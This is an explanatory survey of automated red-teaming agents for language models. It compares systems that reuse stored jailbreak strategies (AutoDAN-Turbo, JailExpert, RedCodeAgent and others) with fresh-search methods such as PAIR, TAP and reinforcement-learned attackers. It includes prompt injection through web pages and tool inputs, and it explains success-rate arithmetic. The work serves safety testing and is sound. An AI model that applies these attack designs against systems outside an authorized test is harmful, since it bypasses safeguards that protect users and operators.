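# Reusing stored attacks or searching for new ones in automated red-teaming agents

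## What red-teaming agents store and what they search for

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's agreement, to find out how it fails. Companies that build large language models (LLMs, the systems that generate text for chatbots and AI agents) red-team them before and after release, looking for inputs that make a model give dangerous instructions, leak private data or misuse the tools it controls. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search problem with a limited number of queries. It gives as reasons that expert testers are expensive and their results are hard to reproduce, and that a fixed list of test prompts, though cheap, covers only the failures people knew about when they wrote it, while the models keep changing. A red-teaming agent is an AI system that carries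 out this search by writing an input, reading the response and then writing another input.

A red-teaming agent can reuse an attack that worked before or search for a new one that fits the current case. Many recent systems do both, and their designers disagree about how much to rely on each.

### Attacker, target and judge

The red-teaming agent is the attacker, and the AI system under test is the target. A judge, which can be a model, a short script or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded. A goal is one specific failure that the attacker has to produce in the target. Most goals come from published lists called benchmarks.

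Suppose a garden center's shopping assistant is instructed never to mention hibiscus, because the store doesn't stock it. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant write the word, and the judge is a script that looks for the word in each reply. The attacker first asks whether there is any hibiscus in stock. The assistant replies that it can't help with that plant, and the script returns a zero. In response to the refusal, the attacker drops the direct question and asks for shrubs with big red flowers. The assistant answers this time, but it suggests camellias, so the script returns another zero. On the third attempt, the attacker asks which flower goes into the tart red tea sold in health-food shops. The assistant answers "hibiscus", and the loop stops. The word comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as an example of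 a success criterion that is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety.

Real systems use the same three roles but add more steps. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework built at Microsoft Research in which each round has seven steps. The system reads its past results, picks a risk category and a testing strategy, fetches a related benchmark case if there is one, writes the test, runs it on the target, has the judge rate the outcome, and saves the full record for the next round. A run lasts for a set number of rounds. If the target is an agent with mock tools, the judge evaluates its actions as well as its words.

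Unlike the hibiscus script, most judges can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges from the red-teaming literature on the same outputs. In their opening example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a person might say it could harm nobody. Across 1,040 responses to one attack on two Meta models, human labels gave success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the spread between judges reading the same text is still a concern. Judging errors matter more for an agent with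 a memory, because it stores a false success and then builds on it.

### Success rates and budgets

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals, or of attacks, that the judge counts as successful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, ASR usually means the share of goals achieved. But *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a red-teaming system from Google, uses the share of executed tests that succeed. If an attacker achieves all ten of its goals but needs ten attempts for each, its ASR is 100% by the first measure and 10% by the second.

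When the unit is the goal, the number of attempts has to come with the figure. ASR within k attempts is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt on a goal has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which climbs quickly. With p at 1% and k at 392, it is 98%. The odd number comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Their method got the best of 392 sampled responses per goal and the rival got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried sending plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, with no attack at all, and sampling 50 responses to each at a very random setting. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of the sophisticated methods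 in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but resampling is clearly a baseline that any attacker has to beat.

Averages also hide differences in difficulty between goals. Suppose single attempts succeed 20% of the time against each of two targets. If every goal has a 20% chance against the first target, ten attempts raise the ASR to 89%. Against the second, a fifth of the goals always work and the rest never do, so the ASR is still 20% after ten attempts. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker that adjusts to the target's replies should exceed the formula's prediction, and the size of that gap is a fair measure of what its search adds.

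Judge errors enter the arithmetic too. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets are equally safe, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first target, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%.

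The search budget is the number of attempts, queries or tokens that an attacker may use. These units are not interchangeable, because one attempt can involve separate calls to the model that writes the attack, the target and the judge. The budget should also include whatever the attacker used to build its memory, because a stored attack came from an earlier search that a cap on attempts per goal doesn't count.

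### Case-based reasoning and retrieval

Solving new problems by reusing solutions to old ones long predates LLMs. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, begin with the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. If the important symptoms match, he starts from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the proposed solution after testing it, and retain whatever is likely to help later.

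Suppose the next forbidden word at the garden center is "jasmine". The attacker retrieves the hibiscus record because the goals are similar. It reuses the question about tea, changing the details to fit. The assistant replies "green tea", so the attacker revises the question to ask about the flower that gives the tea its scent, and this works. It then retains the new question, and perhaps the failed one with a note on what went wrong. Aamodt and Plaza want failures stored too, so that the system avoids repeating them.

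According to Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problems an agent meets tend to recur. Both assumptions are open to doubt in red-teaming. The tea question is no use if the next goal is to make the assistant quote a wrong price. Developers also train their models against the attacks they find, so an attack may stop working because it succeeded earlier.

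LLM-based agents usually handle the retrieve step with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A search component picks relevant passages from a store and adds them to the model's context, the text the model processes when generating a response, so the model can use material that was not in its training data. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish RAG from agent memory by the source of the store, though they concede that the boundary has become blurred. Classical RAG reads from documents that someone else maintains, whereas an agent with a memory writes its own experience back into the store.

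To find relevant passages, the search component needs a measure of similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. In the scheme that Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, set out, the agent retrieves every stored case whose similarity to the new problem is above a threshold. A second threshold governs what it keeps, with credit for a new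 case's novelty and for its effectiveness.

Two texts can have similar embeddings but work very differently. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, checked 108 retrievals by an agent that writes data-analysis code. The average embedding similarity was 0.882, but the average code similarity was 0.305. Stocker takes this as a sign that the agent was borrowing ideas, not copying. It also suggests a risk for an attacker, because embeddings mostly capture the subject, and two goals about the same subject may need quite different attacks.

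### Forms of memory

An agent can store attacks in a very literal or very general form. At the most literal, it keeps the exact prompt and sends it again. This takes no ingenuity and makes a good regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back after a model update. It is also brittle, because repeating the hibiscus question word for word will never produce "jasmine".

The agent can instead use a stored case as an example. It puts the whole record of an earlier attack, including the goal, attempts, replies and verdict, into its context and writes a new attack along the same lines. Hu and colleagues credit this kind of memory with high fidelity because it keeps details that a summary would drop. However, raw records take up a lot of context and are hard to search.

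A strategy library stores more abstract descriptions of attacks. In the garden center example, one might be "ask about something people make from the plant". These descriptions should transfer to more goals than any single prompt. Leake described a related idea in 1996, when some case-based systems already stored the reasoning that led to a solution instead of the solution itself. ASPIRE extends this idea. It argues that concrete attacks often transfer poorly between target agents, so its memory holds advice about searching, such as when to give up on an approach that has stopped producing results. Each item records when the advice applies, the lesson and a recommended action.

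An agent can also store procedures it can run. The attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has a library of attack algorithms and a memory of earlier successes and common failures on similar goals. An agent can call a program directly, test it and combine it with others, whereas a model still has to interpret a description of a strategy.

Finally, the memory can be in the attacker's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker trained to write attacks for whatever goal its input specifies. It doesn't need to look up past attacks, but its developers can't inspect its memory and delete a bad entry. Written records and training can also be combined. Outside red-teaming, *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses records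 of past tool calls to set the rewards in training, so the model's weights come to hold lessons from those cases.

An agent can use its memory to search for new attacks rather than repeat old ones. *AgenticRed* (2026) keeps separate stores of failed and successful attacks, and when it is searching for diversity, it scores candidates higher the farther their attacks are from the stored successes.

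### Forms of search

The hibiscus attempts were an example of refinement within one goal, in which the attacker makes an attempt, reads the reply and adjusts. The attacker can follow one line of attempts or several at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker called MemoAttack in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*. They gave every method a search tree with five levels, a width of four and four branches from each node, allowing at most 80 attempts per goal.

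Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, scores them, discards the weak ones, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the survivors. It repeats this over many generations. The candidates are often prompts, but *AgenticRed* evolves entire red-teaming systems, using a model to propose new designs based on how earlier generations performed.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes an attack, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. Nearly all the searching happens before the test begins. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it searches for attacks and also stores what it learns in the weights. Any error in the judge's verdicts gets trained into the attacker too. Two judges, a small open model and the target itself, were tried during the general-purpose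 attacker's training.

The methods above take the goal as fixed. CART and ASPIRE also search over what to test, using the results of earlier rounds to move between kinds of risk or between routes into the target.

### Two separate choices

In fresh search, the attacker has no access to stored cases from other goals. It still keeps some record while it works on a goal, because otherwise it couldn't learn from the last reply. How hard an agent searches on each goal and how much it carries from one goal to the next are separate design choices, so either can be high or low regardless of the other.

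| | Little search on each goal | Extensive search on each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing carried between goals | One plain request per goal | *AutoPI* (2026) |
| Material carried between goals | Replay of a fixed set of prompts | MemoAttack, by Zhang and colleagues |

*AutoPI* attacks tool-using agents by planting text in the material they read. It handles each benchmark scenario separately, trying one injection after another until one succeeds or the budget runs out, with a model diagnosing each failure. Replay systems instead use a fixed set of prompts prepared in advance, and the target's replies don't change what they send. MemoAttack combines the two approaches by choosing at each step whether to reuse a stored strategy, alter one or invent one. A trained attacker that writes a single attack per goal resembles replay systems in that it carries a great deal between goals and searches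 very little on each, though the attacks it writes can be new.

Because the choices are separate, comparing an agent that has a store with a different agent that lacks one reveals little about the store's effect, since the two usually differ in how they search as well. A cleaner test runs the same agent with the store on and off, on the same budget. Stocker made this on/off comparison for data science, but without equal budgets. In one competition, accuracy was slightly higher with retrieval on (0.8147 against 0.8098) and varied less between runs. In the other, the version without retrieval explored more widely and made the larger gain. With only four runs per setting, these results are at most suggestive.

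People disagree about how useful stored attacks are to a red-teaming agent. A full store may reduce the attempts an agent needs per goal, but this reduction can disappear once the attempts that filled the store are counted. The store may also help the agent achieve goals on which fresh search fails altogether, which needs a separate test. Any attacker will eventually slow down, and people disagree about whether reuse or fresh search stops producing results sooner. They also disagree about what should count as a new failure and how much credit an attacker deserves for another success of an old kind. ASR can't settle that, because an attacker that rewords one attack five hundred times and succeeds every time may have found only one weakness for the developer to fix. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 11 measured the diversity of attacks.

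## The case for reusing stored successes

An attacker without a memory has to work out every goal from the beginning, even if it has just solved an almost identical one. After getting "hibiscus" and "jasmine" out of the garden center's assistant, it would start on "chamomile" with the same direct question, get the same refusal and spend a few more attempts arriving at tea again. Zhang and colleagues, who built MemoAttack, criticize attackers that search separately for each goal for this reason. Such an attacker doesn't carry what it learns from one goal to the next, so it keeps spending effort on rediscovering similar tactics. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to targets in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*. They argue that most attack methods start from the same fixed or random seeds whichever model they face, and repeat the same optimization on each one.

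A toy calculation shows the appeal of reuse. Say there are ten kinds of attack, exactly one works on any given goal, and each attempt tests one kind. An attacker that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. Now let it start with whatever worked last time, and let q be the chance that this works again. If it doesn't, the attacker goes through the other nine in random order, which takes five more attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is

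q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 5q

That comes to 3.5 attempts when q is 50% and 1.5 when q is 90%. Reuse breaks even when q is 10%, the same as the chance that a blind guess works. If the old attack never works again, the attacker makes only half an attempt more per goal. So reuse helps even when goals are only somewhat more alike than chance. The assumptions are generous, though, because real attackers have no complete list of ten attacks, and one that always starts from old attacks may never try an eleventh.

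### The similarity assumption

The size of q depends on how well the two assumptions behind case-based reasoning hold. Leake and Wilson (1999) call them problem-solution regularity, meaning that similar problems have similar solutions, and problem-distribution regularity, meaning that new problems resemble old ones. The first can hold without the second, since an attacker's old attacks might work on every goal that resembles a stored one but don't help if the next goal is unlike any stored goal.

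Leake also argues for reuse where people don't understand the principles of a domain, because their rules about it will be imperfect and records of what happened may be a better guide. This argument suits red-teaming well. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which inputs will make a given model fail, so a record that an attack worked on a similar model is valuable evidence.

*RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that failures cluster. It collected 290 successful attacks on six models and sorted them by strategy. On each model, the five most frequent strategies accounted for more than half of the successes. The same strategy was the most frequent on most of the models, accounting for 58.7% of the successes on GPT-4 and 37.2% on Gemini Pro. These figures are shares of successes, not success rates, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Some of the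 clustering may come from the attacker itself, because RedAgent consults a memory of past successes when it chooses a strategy, so a strategy that works early gets more tries and therefore more successes. Beyond the most common strategies, the models had different weak points, and the strategies that worked on a given model varied with the category of the goal.

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether prompts that made one image generator produce unsafe pictures also worked on similar generators. Of the prompts that worked on the standard version of Stable Diffusion, 93.8% also worked on a version with weak safeguards, 72.1% on one with strong safeguards and 54.7% on the most heavily protected version. Of the prompts found on the version with strong safeguards, 99.4% worked on the standard one. This suggests building the store on a hard target and reusing it on easier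 ones. But all of these targets are versions of one model, which is close to the best case for transfer.

### A short list of examples

FLIRT, which Mehrabi's team built at Amazon, uses only a short list of prompts as its memory. It relies on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. The attacker receives an instruction and four example prompts, then writes another prompt of the same kind. People write the first examples. The target turns the new prompt into a picture, and two image classifiers act as the judge. If they find the picture unsafe, the prompt becomes a candidate for the list.

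The list has a fixed length, so a new example has to replace an old one, and Mehrabi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which. In a queue, the newest success goes in and the oldest example drops out. The human-written seeds soon disappear, and the attacks can drift away from what the testers wanted. In a stack, only the top example changes, so the remaining seeds keep the attacks on topic. A third rule scores the current list and every list that a single swap would produce, and keeps the one with the highest value of

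λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × diversity

Effectiveness is the sum of the judge's scores for the prompts on the list. Diversity is the sum of 1 minus the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. The two λs set how much each part counts.

For example, a list might hold two prompts, A and B, with effectiveness 0.9 and 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. The attacker then finds a new prompt, C, with effectiveness 0.8. C is nearly a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.9, and its similarity to B is 0.2. If only effectiveness counts, C replaces B, because A and C total 1.7 while A and B total 1.5. If both λs are 1, A and B score highest at 2.3, compared with 2.2 for B and C and 1.8 for A and C, so the list doesn't change.

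Mehrabi and colleagues compared FLIRT with an earlier method that generates a large pool of prompts and draws its examples from it. On the standard version of Stable Diffusion, 85.2% of FLIRT's prompts succeeded when its scoring rule gave no weight to diversity, compared with 33.6% for the earlier method. They argue that the pool limits the earlier method because it may contain no good attacks to imitate, whereas FLIRT's examples can improve with every success.

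Those image generators are long out of date, but the design is still in use. Amazon (2025) adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models, starting with seeds that human evaluators had identified and feeding each round's successes into the next. Amazon also used this loop to look for harmless requests that the models wrongly refused. *FERRET* (2026) describes a successor to FLIRT that conducts whole conversations and can attack with images as well as text. In a human study of single-turn attacks, its success rate was 6%, compared with 4.8% for FLIRT.

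### Retrieving whole records

FLIRT puts its whole list into the context every time, which is possible only because the list is short. A larger store needs a way to pick out relevant cases. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker for code agents, which write and run programs. Its memory starts empty. After each success, the attacker saves a full record, including the user's risk scenario and description, every tool call with its reason and duration, the target's replies, the verdict and the attacker's own reflections. Guo and colleagues want the attacker to use these records to choose its tools, "rather than starting from scratch with each new task".

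To choose records for a new goal, RedCodeAgent computes a score for each one:

score = scenario similarity + description similarity − 0.02 × length

Both similarities are cosine similarities between embeddings, and the length is the number of steps in the recorded attack. The three highest-scoring records go into the attacker's context.

| Stored case | Scenario similarity | Description similarity | Steps | Score |
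|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4 | 1.6 − 0.08 = 1.52 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 12 | 1.7 − 0.24 = 1.46 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.18 |

B is the closest match, but A ranks first because it took fewer steps. Five extra steps cancel out 0.1 of similarity. This penalty saves time, as intended, but it also lowers the rank of successes that took many steps, and those may be the only records that show how to deal with a difficult target.

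This memory stores only successful attacks. A stored record includes the failed steps that came before the success, but the memory keeps no record of goals the attacker never achieved. The attacker can therefore repeat the same failed approach on the next similar goal.

RedCodeAgent succeeded on 72% of the cases in its main benchmark against one code agent, compared with 55% for the unmodified test requests. It also had five attack tools, so the gain can't all be attributed to its memory. The benchmark suits a memory unusually well because its 810 cases consist of 27 risk scenarios with 30 cases each, so after one success, up to 29 other cases share the same scenario. The same may be true for a company that tests one product against a fixed list of risks, but not for a team looking for risks that nobody has listed.

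RedCodeAgent's two similarities both compare goals, so they mostly pick up the subject and not the method of attack. JailExpert, the system that Wang and colleagues built explicitly on case-based reasoning, deals with this by subtraction. For each stored attack, it embeds the plain request and the finished prompt, and computes

drift = embedding of the finished prompt − embedding of the plain request

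A request and the attack prompt made from it concern the same subject, so subtracting the request's embedding from the prompt's should cancel most of the subject and leave what the attack added. As a simplified example, suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for the subject and the second for the method. One attack turns a request at (5, 0) into a prompt at (5, 3), and another turns (1, 0) into (1, 3). The cosine similarity of the finished prompts is only 0.76, but both drifts (prompt minus request) are (0, 3). Real embeddings don't separate subject and method so neatly.

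JailExpert groups its cases by drift and chooses a representative method for each group, favoring methods that are common and have a good success record. For a new goal, it writes one trial prompt per group, ranks the groups by how well these prompts match them, and tries the prompts in that order. If one fails, it looks within the same group for a similar case with a good record. It keeps a running count of each case's successes and failures.

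### Storing the difference between two attempts

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any text that raises the score of the reply when added to a prompt, so its judge has to give graded scores instead of a yes or no. The system draws two attempts from its log, and if one scored higher, another model compares the prompts and summarizes what changed. The system then stores this summary in its library with a name, an example and the gain in score.

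In the garden center example, a graded judge might score the refusal of the direct question 1 and the reply to the tea question 10. The summary of the strategy would be something like "ask about a product made from the plant", with a gain of 9. AutoDAN-Turbo would file it under the embedding of the refusal, the lower-scoring reply. If the assistant later refused a question about jasmine in similar words, AutoDAN-Turbo would retrieve the strategy, because the similar wording suggests the kind of obstacle that the strategy has overcome before.

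Retrieval has two steps. To end up with k strategies, the system first finds the 2k entries whose stored replies are most similar to the latest one, and then keeps the k with the largest gains. If k is 2 and the four closest entries have gains of 1, 6, 3 and 4, it keeps the ones with 6 and 4. What it tells the attacker next depends on the gains:

- If the best gain is above 5, the attacker should use that strategy.
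- If the best gain is lower, the attacker receives all the strategies with gains between 2 and 5 and may combine them.
- If even the best gain is below 2, the attacker should avoid these strategies and devise others.

The attacker can't use the library on its first attempt at a goal such as "chamomile", even if the library is full, because the lookup needs a reply and there isn't one yet.

Liu and colleagues built the library on 50 requests and added to it during five passes through the 400 goals of HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They then froze it for the final test, where the average ASR over eight models was 57.7%, against 33.1% for the best rival method given the same total number of iterations. However, the final test used the same 400 goals, so the library already contained lessons from them. This overlap matters less than it might, since the ASR fell by less than four percentage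 points on requests from other datasets. The design also still works fairly well on much newer models. When Zhang and colleagues compared AutoDAN-Turbo with MemoAttack on Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 75% and 78% of the goals, respectively.

A weakness of the design is that it measures each gain from a single comparison. The two prompts can differ in many ways, and the summarizing model has to infer which differences mattered. Liu and colleagues reduced the effect of sampling luck by removing most of the randomness from the models' output, but a wrong inference still goes into the library with a large gain recorded for it.

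### Success rates and new methods

Recording how often a stored attack works is one way to find out whether its success was a fluke. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker a toolbox of attack methods and a memory with three parts. A long-term store holds earlier test cases and the methods used on them, which the attacker looks up by embedding similarity. Running statistics track each method's success rate, query cost and number of uses. A short-term record lists what the attacker has already tried on the current case.

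The number of uses matters because a method that worked 40 times out of 50 is probably a better choice than one that worked on its only try, even though its success rate is 80% rather than 100%. AutoRedTeamer also keeps success rates for sequences of methods, since two that do poorly alone may do well together. A model uses these records to pick the next method, balancing proven combinations against rarely used ones.

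A second agent can add attacks to the toolbox. It searches a database of research papers for attacks published in the past year, rates them for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising ones. It also proposes new attacks that combine ideas from several papers. Each attack must succeed at least 30% of the time on part of HarmBench, or the agent reworks its code. This keeps broken attacks out of the toolbox, but it might also keep out an attack that works on one goal in ten, even if no other attack works on those goals.

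Zhou and colleagues started with four human-designed methods, and the agent added eight. On Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, the full toolbox reached an ASR of 82%, compared with 75% for the human-designed methods alone and 78% for the agent's additions alone. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28% and AutoDAN-Turbo only 2%, although AutoDAN-Turbo reached 96% on Mixtral 8x7B in the same tests. A method built around stored strategies can therefore do extremely well on one target and almost always fail on another, which seriously limits the idea that targets fail in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues also warn that AutoRedTeamer may overfit to one model's weaknesses and that its results could falsely reassure people.

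### What happens to the failures

RedAgent tags each stored success with the type of goal, the strategy and the key parts of the prompt, and keeps separate short-term notes on its last few attempts. If a prompt fails but its strategy has often worked before, the attacker can send the same prompt again, since the failure may have been bad luck. *Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks web agents through hidden text in web pages. Its library stores strategies as written descriptions or as code, each with a score out of 10. The attacker retrieves the ten strategies whose original tasks are most similar to the current one, randomly alters those that scored below 5 and combines those that scored above 5.

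| System | What it stores | How it finds an entry | What it does with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | A few successful prompts | Uses the whole list | Drops them |
| RedCodeAgent | Full records of successful attacks | Similarity of goals, minus a penalty for length | Keeps only those that came before a success |
| JailExpert | Prompts and methods, with counts | Drift, then success record | Counts them against the cases involved |
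| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategies with examples and score gains | Similarity of the target's replies, then score gain | Compares them with better attempts |
| AutoRedTeamer | Past cases and success rates | Similarity of test cases, plus success rates | Lowers the success rates |
| RedAgent | Tagged successes | Type of goal | Keeps brief notes for the current goal |
| Genesis | Scored strategies | Similarity of tasks | Stores weak strategies and alters them later |

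Most of these systems make some use of failures. Leake argues that a system can use a failure both as a warning and as a sign of what it still has to learn. ASPIRE, by He and colleagues, stores lessons from both successes and failures and labels each one as productive or cautionary. It draws the lessons from turning points, such as a change of approach that restarted a stalled search, rather than from a summary of the whole run.

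However, a failure is weaker evidence than a success. If the judge is right, one success proves that an attack can work. But an attack that works 20% of the time will fail on its first try 80% of the time, and an attacker that rules out attacks after one failure would then discard it. This favors systems that count each attack's successes and failures over those that keep a list of attacks to avoid.

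### The risk of repetition

An obvious objection to reusing stored successes is that the attacker can end up repeating itself, because each success makes the same attack more likely to be used again. When FLIRT used its scoring rule with no weight on diversity, 90.8% of its prompts succeeded against the version of Stable Diffusion with medium safeguards, but only 30.8% of the prompts were unique. With a different attacker model, 86.6% succeeded against the version with weak safeguards, but only 3.9% were unique, or about 39 different prompts in 1,000 rounds. The real variety may have been even lower, because a reworded copy counts as unique. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that once the attacker finds a prompt that works, it keeps writing the same one or something close to it.

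Larger stores have a related problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that when nobody manages a store, redundant and outdated entries crowd out the reliable ones, and that lucky successes become hard to tell apart from useful strategies.

Mehrabi and colleagues use a diversity term to discourage repetition. Giving it more weight made the prompts more varied but somewhat less effective. The term only compares the few prompts currently on the attacker's list, so it doesn't stop the attacker from returning to one that dropped off earlier.

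AutoDAN-Turbo has several safeguards against repetition. The summarizing model is given the strategies already in the library so that it won't define the same one twice, and the attacker can combine strategies into new ones. When the retrieved strategies have all scored poorly, the attacker has to devise others. But the objection is about repeating strategies that work, and this last rule doesn't prevent that. A strategy with a gain above 5 goes straight back into use, however many times the attacker has used it before.

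AutoRedTeamer favors underused methods and adds new ones from research papers, even when the old ones still work. ASPIRE goes further by letting the system weaken or ignore a retrieved lesson if evidence from the current target contradicts it.

Supporters of reuse can also answer that repetition is often fine. If a company wants to know which of 400 goals its model fails on, and one strategy achieves 300 of them, using it 300 times is a quick way to find out. The attacker could use the attempts it saved on the other 100. Not all designs do this. AutoDAN-Turbo allows up to 150 attempts per goal and RedCodeAgent up to 35 steps per test case, so attempts saved on an easy goal don't go to a hard one.

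## The case for searching anew

A stored attack is evidence about the target at the time the attack worked, and the developer may since have trained the target to resist it. Suppose the garden center's assistant has 200 weaknesses, and an attacker has stored one working attack for each of 20 of them. The developer then trains the assistant until all 20 attacks fail. Replaying the stored attacks now gives an ASR of 0%, down from 100%, but 180 of the 200 weaknesses remain.

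Even those 20 repairs may be shallow. The assistant could learn to refuse the stored questions about tea but still answer differently worded ones. This is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the general lesson. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) cite this risk in *GPT-Red* as a reason for building an attacker at OpenAI that keeps searching. Existing collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can quickly learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

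*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the computer security standard that a defense is robust only if it withstands the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. The paper objects to tests that reuse published attacks that worked on an earlier model, and to tests that run a generic attack algorithm with little computing power. The researchers tailored their attacks to each of 12 recent defenses and used a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

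This is a strong argument against replaying a fixed set of attacks, but a weaker one against an agent like JailExpert or AutoDAN-Turbo, which rewrites what it retrieves and reacts to the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues compared adaptive attackers with fixed or weak ones. They did not compare attackers with and without a memory. A supporter of fresh search can still reply that stored attacks influence where the agent looks first, and that old successes are a poor guide to a target that has since been trained on them.

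### Refining an attack for one goal

The simplest form of fresh search starts every goal with an empty record. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which works much like the hibiscus attempts. After each failure, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes an improved prompt along with a short assessment of what needed to change. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. The attacker starts with some knowledge because its instructions contain examples written by people, but it takes nothing from one goal to the next.

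PAIR can run N of these conversations in parallel, each for up to K rounds, so it uses at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues generally got good results from many short conversations and settled on 30 conversations of up to three rounds, or at most 90 queries. PAIR could then revise each opening attempt only twice, so some of its success must come from having 30 different openings rather than from learning what the target responds to.

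PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on 48% against GPT-4. Successful attacks took an average of ten queries on Vicuna and about 24 on GPT-4. These averages exclude failed goals, on which PAIR used its whole query budget. An older method that optimized prompts token by token succeeded on 56% of goals against Vicuna, with about 256,000 queries per goal. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2, so a few rounds of adaptation were not enough against the more heavily safety-trained models of the time.

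*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR by letting each attempt branch. Its system, TAP, might start a round with three prompts that try to get "chamomile" out of the garden center's assistant. The attacker writes four variations of each, for 12 in total. An evaluator model removes any that no longer pursue the goal, such as a question about opening hours. TAP sends the remaining prompts (say, eight) to the target, scores the replies, and keeps the three best prompts for the next round. It stops when an attack succeeds or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

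Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part of TAP at a time to measure what each contributed. The full system succeeded on 84% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%. Without pruning, which removes weak prompts, its success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full system's, but it used nearly twice as many queries. So branching produced most of the extra successes, and pruning kept the number of queries down. The models they attacked are now outdated, but the design is still in use. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP, and Zhang and colleagues used a similar tree when they compared MemoAttack with its rivals.

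### Training an attacker

PAIR and TAP pay for the whole search again at every goal, whereas an attacker trained by reinforcement learning does most of its searching before the test. Training brings back the problem of repetition, though, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose a question about chamomile tea works 90% of the time and a question about chamomile soap works 80% of the time. If the attacker asks about tea with probability p and about soap otherwise, its expected reward is

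0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

This is highest when p is 1, so the attacker does best by never mentioning soap, even though the soap question exposes a second weakness and works nearly as often. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that ordinary training also gives the attacker no reason to look for a third question once it has two that work.

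The proposed remedy is a novelty reward. The attacker still earns a reward for a successful attack and loses reward if its prompts drift too far from natural language. It also earns one bonus for randomness and another for writing prompts unlike any it wrote earlier in training. The system measures similarity by shared runs of words and by the cosine similarity of embeddings. Repeating an attack lowers the novelty bonus, which pushes the attacker to try different ones.

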